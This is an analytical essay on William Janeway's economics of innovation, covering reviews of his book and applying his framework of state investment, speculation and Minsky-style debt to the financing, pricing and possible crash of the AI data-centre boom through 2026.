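Janeway's recent columns extend the argument from innovation to resilience. *False Economies* (January 2025) argues that companies spend too little on spare stock and second suppliers, as they do on research, because they bear the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others. The Covid-19 pandemic exposed this underspending when supply chains designed to keep costs down broke. In May 2024, he had written about "mesoeconomics", the study of the networks of firms that lie between a single market and the whole economy.

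Janeway welcomed President Biden's infrastructure and clean-energy laws as a "down payment" on reviving public investment at the technological frontier. He wrote *False Economies* as Elon Musk was preparing to make efficiency the guiding principle of the second Trump administration, and answered with the example of the Second World War. The historian Alexander Field calculates that the efficiency of American manufacturing fell by about 5 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, almost wiping out the gains of the previous two years, yet the United States still produced enough to win. Janeway asks whether the waste helped make such rapid production possible. The victory isn't proof that it did, because a better-organised effort might have produced even more.

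In October 2025 Blank described sweeping cuts to American science. Universities do about half of the country's basic research, and federal agencies supply about $60 billion of the $109 billion that universities spend on all research each year. Blank expects venture capital to suffer too, because venture funds want products within three to seven years and depend on others to pay for the decades of work before that. By May 2026 Janeway was accusing the administration of being "hellbent on destroying the capacity of the American state". If they are right, the damage will appear slowly, because today's start-ups rely on research that the government funded long ago.

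### What reviewers made of it

Some of the best-known praise for the book comes from people close to Janeway. Cambridge University Press lists endorsements from Tim O'Reilly and Adair Turner alongside its press reviews. According to a University of Minnesota speaker biography, Janeway has been a director of O'Reilly's company. Turner chaired the institute that Janeway co-founded, and George Soros, who endorsed the first edition, was another of its founders. The publisher's list also includes the Nobel laureates George Akerlof and Jean Tirole. Their opinions carry weight, but publishers print only favorable endorsements.

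The independent reviews were also favourable, and their criticism was mild. Kirkus Reviews called the second edition "a stunning display of insight and erudition". Thiago Malafaia (2014), in the Brazilian journal Mural Internacional, stressed Janeway's warning that Western countries might lose their lead in innovation if the state retreated. The economist Diane Coyle (2018), in *Finance, the state and innovation*, emphasised how fragile Janeway's system is and how easily things could have turned out differently, and found his history of computing more persuasive than "simplistic accounts emphasising either the government or the market".

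Nicolas Colin, co-founder of the start-up investor The Family, applied the book to Europe in *The Pas de Deux of the State and Venture Capital*, a 2018 review for Le Monde. He argued that European venture funds struggle because they have no Google or Amazon nearby to buy their companies and find it hard to list them in New York. He also described the state's role as correcting everyone else's short-term thinking. This is close to the market-failure argument that Janeway considers inadequate, which suggests that public research is hard to defend without that argument.

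Unni thought many of the book's elements were familiar from earlier writers but the synthesis was new. He did not agree with every conclusion, though he did not list his disagreements. Janeway openly acknowledges his debts to Keynes, Minsky and Schumpeter. His own contribution is clearest in comparison with Mariana Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State*, which Jeff Madrick (2014) reviewed together with Janeway's book in the New York Review of Books. Mazzucato and Janeway both credit the American government with creating the digital industries, but Janeway thinks speculators were also necessary.

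David Warsh, who reviewed the book for strategy+business, was more sceptical. He pointed out that the three-player game is not standard economics, and he teased Janeway for predicting a low-carbon economy while trying to inflate the bubble that would pay for it, by presenting climate change as a threat on the scale of Communism. Janeway's best reply is that clean energy needed the kind of long public investment that silicon had received, and that Americans have rarely paid for such things without a mission. But a mission needs broad agreement, and there has not been broad agreement on climate change in the United States. Janeway's other forecast, that China would try to lead the shift to a low-carbon economy, has held up better, as China now makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries.

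Other readers found the book difficult. Publishers Weekly called it a "dense tome" best suited to people who already know the markets. The blogger at Acquisition Talk followed Janeway's account of how the state and speculators supply new technology, but got lost when the book turned to Keynes and demand. Janeway connects the two subjects by claiming that full employment encourages risky investment, but he could have made that claim more prominent.

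The toughest challenge to Janeway's history is the biochemist Terence Kealey's *No to ARPA*, which is not a review of the book. Kealey disputes both the market-failure argument and the credit ARPA gets for American technology. After Congress restricted the agency to defence work in the early 1970s, several of its leading figures left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which pioneered the laser printer and Ethernet networking. Kealey concludes that American success came after ARPA's decline.

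Most of this fits Janeway's account. The researchers who moved to Xerox had built their careers with ARPA funding, and the agency's network was already running. Xerox could afford the centre because it dominated the market for copiers, so it belongs with Bell Labs among the monopolies that paid for research. Kealey also credits Xerox with the computer mouse, which Douglas Engelbart had invented in the 1960s with government funding. Kealey's stronger point is that nobody knows what private companies would have developed if the government had spent less.

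## The framework applied to the AI investment boom

### What Janeway has written about AI

Janeway wrote two cautious essays about AI for Project Syndicate in 2025. *In AI We Trust?* (Janeway, 2025), published that February, describes large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as prediction machines that learn from past text and make errors they cannot detect or correct. His wider worry was that the past can be a poor guide to the future. A French bank analyst in 1913 had decades of data on Russian bonds but could not have predicted from them that the bonds would be worthless by 1918.

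The second essay, *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, published on 7 November 2025, applies Janeway's tests of focus and locus. On focus, he put language models in the same class as railways and electricity, whose main uses took decades to appear, and warned that anyone expecting quick returns would probably be disappointed. He was less worried about locus, because the big technology companies were still paying for most of the construction with their own cash. But OpenAI planned to invest at least $1 trillion over five years, and he thought spending on that scale would require heavy borrowing.

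He was also suspicious of the circular financing that connects chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and AI labs such as OpenAI. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends it renting computers from a cloud company, which spends $8 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in new sales, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything. This can work if the lab finds paying customers in time. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses the sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

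Investors seem to understand the connection. On 4 December 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent and Nvidia's 8 percent after a report that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). A difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before also contributed to the fall in Nvidia's shares.

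Janeway concluded that a crash might do less harm if it came early. It would stop companies from building data centres that nobody would use, and from borrowing the money to build them. No early crash came, and companies borrowed much more over the following year.

### How much of the money is borrowed

The five companies building the most data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* reports that together they sold an average of $28 billion in bonds a year from 2021 to 2024. They sold $121 billion in 2025 and about $170 billion in roughly the first half of 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, the largest ever, raised $81 billion.

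Janeway's warning seemed premature in January 2026, when the research firm Haver Analytics looked for signs of the kind of instability Minsky described and found that large American firms were still funding much of their AI investment internally. By the summer that was changing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Google was spending $1.15 on equipment, land and other large purchases for every dollar its business generated, and was covering the difference partly by borrowing and partly by selling shares. Analysts expected all five companies to have negative free cash flow in 2027, meaning they would spend more on investment than their operations brought in.

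Even so, the research note *The Capex Cycle* (2026) reported in June that operating cash flow, not debt, was paying for most of the building. Both descriptions can be true. Google spends $1.15 for every dollar of operating cash flow, so its own business still pays for 87 percent of its purchases. Oracle is much more exposed. Its capital spending reached 174 percent of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, so its business paid for only 57 percent, and its credit rating is one notch above junk, according to The Next Web (2026).

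Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the five companies, including $1.3 trillion in lease payments. Alphabet's commitments had grown almost eightfold in a year. Meta had promised more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that had not yet started, some lasting 30 years. The total includes some payments that have little to do with AI, such as those for content. But a signed lease is much like a loan, because Meta must pay it whether or not it needs the building.

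Sorting AI companies into Minsky's three kinds of borrower, which Janeway's essay does not do, shows where the danger lies. Google and Oracle both have positive operating cash flow, which American companies measure after interest, so they can pay the interest on their debts. They borrow to grow. OpenAI is closer to Ponzi finance, because it can't pay its bills from its sales. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, Forlini reports, and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That reserve would last almost three years at the present rate, and is the kind Janeway's rule of Cash and Control recommends. However, by late 2025 OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to future computing capacity, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025). Cloud companies have borrowed to build for customers like OpenAI, so if OpenAI had to cut back, some of those companies could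 move closer to Ponzi finance too.

Smaller cloud companies have also borrowed from private credit funds, using their chips as collateral, although a chip can lose much of its value as soon as a better one comes out. The funds' investors would bear the first losses. But many of the funds borrow from banks, and outsiders don't know how much of the risk ends up with those banks.

Others have reached conclusions close to Janeway's by different routes. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* distinguishes a stock market bubble in AI from a credit bubble underneath it, and presents the credit bubble as more worrying. The investor Paul Kedrosky thinks most Western bubbles come from government, technology, property or credit. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026), he argues that the AI boom is unusual in combining all four, and that only the railways may be comparable. On Janeway's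 locus test, AI now looks more like the American railroads, which relied on bonds, than like the internet companies of 1999. This comparison is an inference from Janeway's framework, since the figures behind it are newer than his essay.

### Why a useful product might not pay

Janeway's argument about prices would matter even if nobody had borrowed anything and AI worked perfectly. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a model and the equipment to run it, then sells a billion units of service that cost $1 each to supply. Its average cost is $11 a unit. If it charges $11, a rival with an equally good model can take its customers at $10 and still put $9 from each sale towards its own fixed costs. The first lab would rather match that price than lose the sale, and the same reasoning applies to each further cut until the price gets close to $1.

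| Price per unit | Revenue | Running costs | Left to cover the $10 billion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $11 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | None |
| $6 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

The table assumes one lab makes all the sales. If two labs each spend $10 billion and split the customers evenly, the average cost rises to $21. American railroads had the same problem, and Janeway notes that such industries have usually ended up as cartels or regulated monopolies.

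Prices have fallen. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens, or fragments of words, that a customer fed into the model. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model. But these figures don't prove Janeway right, because better chips and more efficient models have also cut running costs. A lab is no worse off if its price and its costs fall by the same amount.

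The more serious problem is that each advance quickly becomes cheap. A railway company lays its track once and has decades to earn back the cost, but an AI lab has to earn back the cost of a model before rivals match it, and then pay for the next one. Project Syndicate's *Why AI Is Unlike Previous Tech Booms* (2026) argues that the whole industry's need for capital will not fade as it matures and may even grow.

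OpenAI's results give Janeway some support. According to his essay, it lost $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024. By November 2026 its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, but they had not grown for two months and were about 20 percent below its own target. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that it made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. On an annual basis, both its sales and its losses have grown more than tenfold since 2024. Google was also gaining customers, and Amazon had just released an open model.

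Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. Its total operating losses since its founding are smaller than OpenAI's in that one quarter, and in early December its shares were 45 percent above their November offering price. Lorica's *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (2026) describes a prospectus with explosive revenue growth and improving economics, but also growing commitments to buy computing power and a heavy dependence on coding. Some of OpenAI's trouble came from programmers who preferred Anthropic's model. If customers care that much about which model they use, models are not yet a commodity, and their price does not have to fall to running cost.

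The industry as a whole is also earning more than Janeway's argument suggests. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. So far, companies have not built ahead of paying customers, as they did in earlier booms that ended badly. But revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year, to about 2.7 times its current level in two years, to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have already promised to build. Any revenue from labs that rent computers with investors' money is also part of the circular financing Janeway described.

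Janeway made a safer prediction about the consumer market, that labs would end up competing for advertising. He cited estimates that only about 11 million people, roughly 1.5 percent of users, paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI now has an advertising business, which it says is growing rapidly.

### Errors and the cost of checking

Janeway reported mixed evidence about AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had found that AI assistance raised customer service workers' productivity by 15 percent, and that of the least experienced by more than 30 percent. He also cited an MIT survey, which he admitted was less rigorous, that found 95 percent of corporate trials failing. He was most doubtful about tasks where mistakes are expensive, such as programming. A junior programmer with AI can write code very quickly, but senior engineers then have to check it, which may take as much time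 as the junior saved.

Anthropic's growth is indirect evidence against this fear. The company depends heavily on coding, as Lorica notes, and its customers probably wouldn't keep spending more on tools whose errors cost them as much as the tools save. But sales reflect what customers expect to gain from AI rather than what they have gained, and some companies may still be experimenting.

Even if checking the code took no time, a company that doubled its coding speed would not necessarily finish twice as much software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it with users and persuade people to want it.

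Janeway's more general claim, that language models cannot detect or correct their own errors, is out of date. Coding agents now run the programs they write, read the error messages and try again, and can finish jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day. In mathematics, labs have their models write proofs in a form that a separate program can check line by line. Models still sometimes state falsehoods confidently, so Janeway's concern remains reasonable for work that nobody can check easily, such as legal advice or a business forecast.

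### DeLong and Storm

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, answered the November essay on the day it appeared. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, he called the essay "very good as it goes" but "greatly oversimplified". He counted at least twelve forces at work in the AI boom, only half of them familiar from earlier productive bubbles.

The most important new feature of the AI boom is that the biggest spenders are already near-monopolists. Google and Microsoft are betting on future profits, but they also fear that a company with a better model will take the profits they already have, so it can make sense for them to spend heavily on AI that earns very little. Janeway's story of speculators hoping to sell their shares to somebody else doesn't cover this motive. His account of AT&T and IBM paying for research out of monopoly profits comes closer, although those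 companies felt much safer. DeLong also mentions people who invest because they expect AI to bring salvation or catastrophe.

DeLong agrees with Janeway that the AI labs will probably end up selling a commodity, but he is more cheerful about it because he thinks AI could be a terrible investment and still make most people better off. If competition forces the price from $11 to $1, the $10 that investors lose on each unit goes to the customers. He compares AI with web search, email and spreadsheets, which transformed work while most of the benefit went to users.

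Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, is much more pessimistic than either of them. His working paper *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), published by the institute Janeway co-founded, argues that the strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money "must fail" and that the data centre bubble will pop. American Affairs (2026) also doubts that language models will get much better at solving problems in the near term, and predicts a collapse unless users become far more productive.

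The technical half of this pessimism now looks wrong, because models improved enormously in 2026. The financial half could still be right. Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries found about 200 booms that required a large physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Many of those technologies worked well. Bicycles, for example, are still in use, though British bicycle makers went through such a bust in the 1890s.

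### What would be left after a crash

Janeway's case for productive bubbles depends on something useful surviving them. Railway companies went bankrupt, but "no one tore up the railroad tracks", as he writes in the November essay. Fibre-optic cable from the dot-com years still carries traffic.

AI chips don't last nearly as long as fibre. Technology companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips can make old ones uneconomic sooner because the old ones use more electricity for the same work. *The Capex Cycle* also finds that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of AI than it did of the cost of fibre.

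Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, with $60 million in chips that last five years and $40 million in buildings and power connections that last 25. If value declines evenly and the centre stands idle for its first five years because of a crash, the chips end up worth nothing and the rest is worth $32 million. A $100 million cable that lasts 30 years would still be worth $83 million after the same delay. These numbers are only an illustration, and Janeway's essay does not make the comparison, but they show that the long delays he describes, which were merely inconvenient for railways, would be much more destructive for AI.

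Two things could make the outcome better. First, new owners might buy the chips cheaply and use them straight away, and demand for AI is already far greater than demand for mail order was when America laid its first railway tracks. Second, much of AI's value is in software and knowledge. Anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost, and the engineers who built it can move to other companies. A published model goes out of date, but the methods behind it can help train the next one.

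This complicates Janeway's case for an early crash. If investors had stopped funding the boom in November 2025, they would have lost less and left fewer data centres half-finished. But they would also have funded less of the following year's progress, and nobody can say how much of that progress would have happened anyway. By Janeway's own reasoning about Schumpeterian waste, no one could have known in advance which spending would be useful.

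### The state's part in the boom

Janeway's November essay barely mentions the state, which is odd given its place in his framework. Yet the history of AI fits the upstream part of the framework well. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, and ARPA supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon from the 1960s. Much of this work produced little for decades, and private investors repeatedly lost interest in it. Janeway noted in *In AI We Trust?* that it took two generations to get from the perceptron to today's language models, which use a similar design on vastly more powerful computers. But Google researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in 2017, so a rich company's laboratory also contributed.

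Debate has since turned to who will pay if the boom fails. On 5 November 2025, two days before Janeway's essay appeared, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. Such a guarantee lowers borrowing costs because lenders know that taxpayers will cover their losses. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied wanting government guarantees for its data centres, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

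The denials did not reassure everyone. Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, co-wrote a Wall Street Journal article titled "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business". In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. Minsky had the same worry about rescues.

Janeway's framework suggests that the state could protect the economy without rescuing AI companies, although he has not applied it to AI himself. After a crash, the state could run deficits and lend to banks while letting AI companies fail and new owners buy their data centres, as happened with fibre. This becomes harder as banks and pension funds hold more of the AI companies' debt, because the companies' failure would then hurt the people the state is trying to protect.

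In 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed that governments nationalise AI labs that markets reject. A government could probably buy such a lab cheaply and run it without needing to make a profit. But it would have to keep paying to train new models, and would need a mission that voters were willing to fund. France's single national computer company failed, which is another reason for caution.
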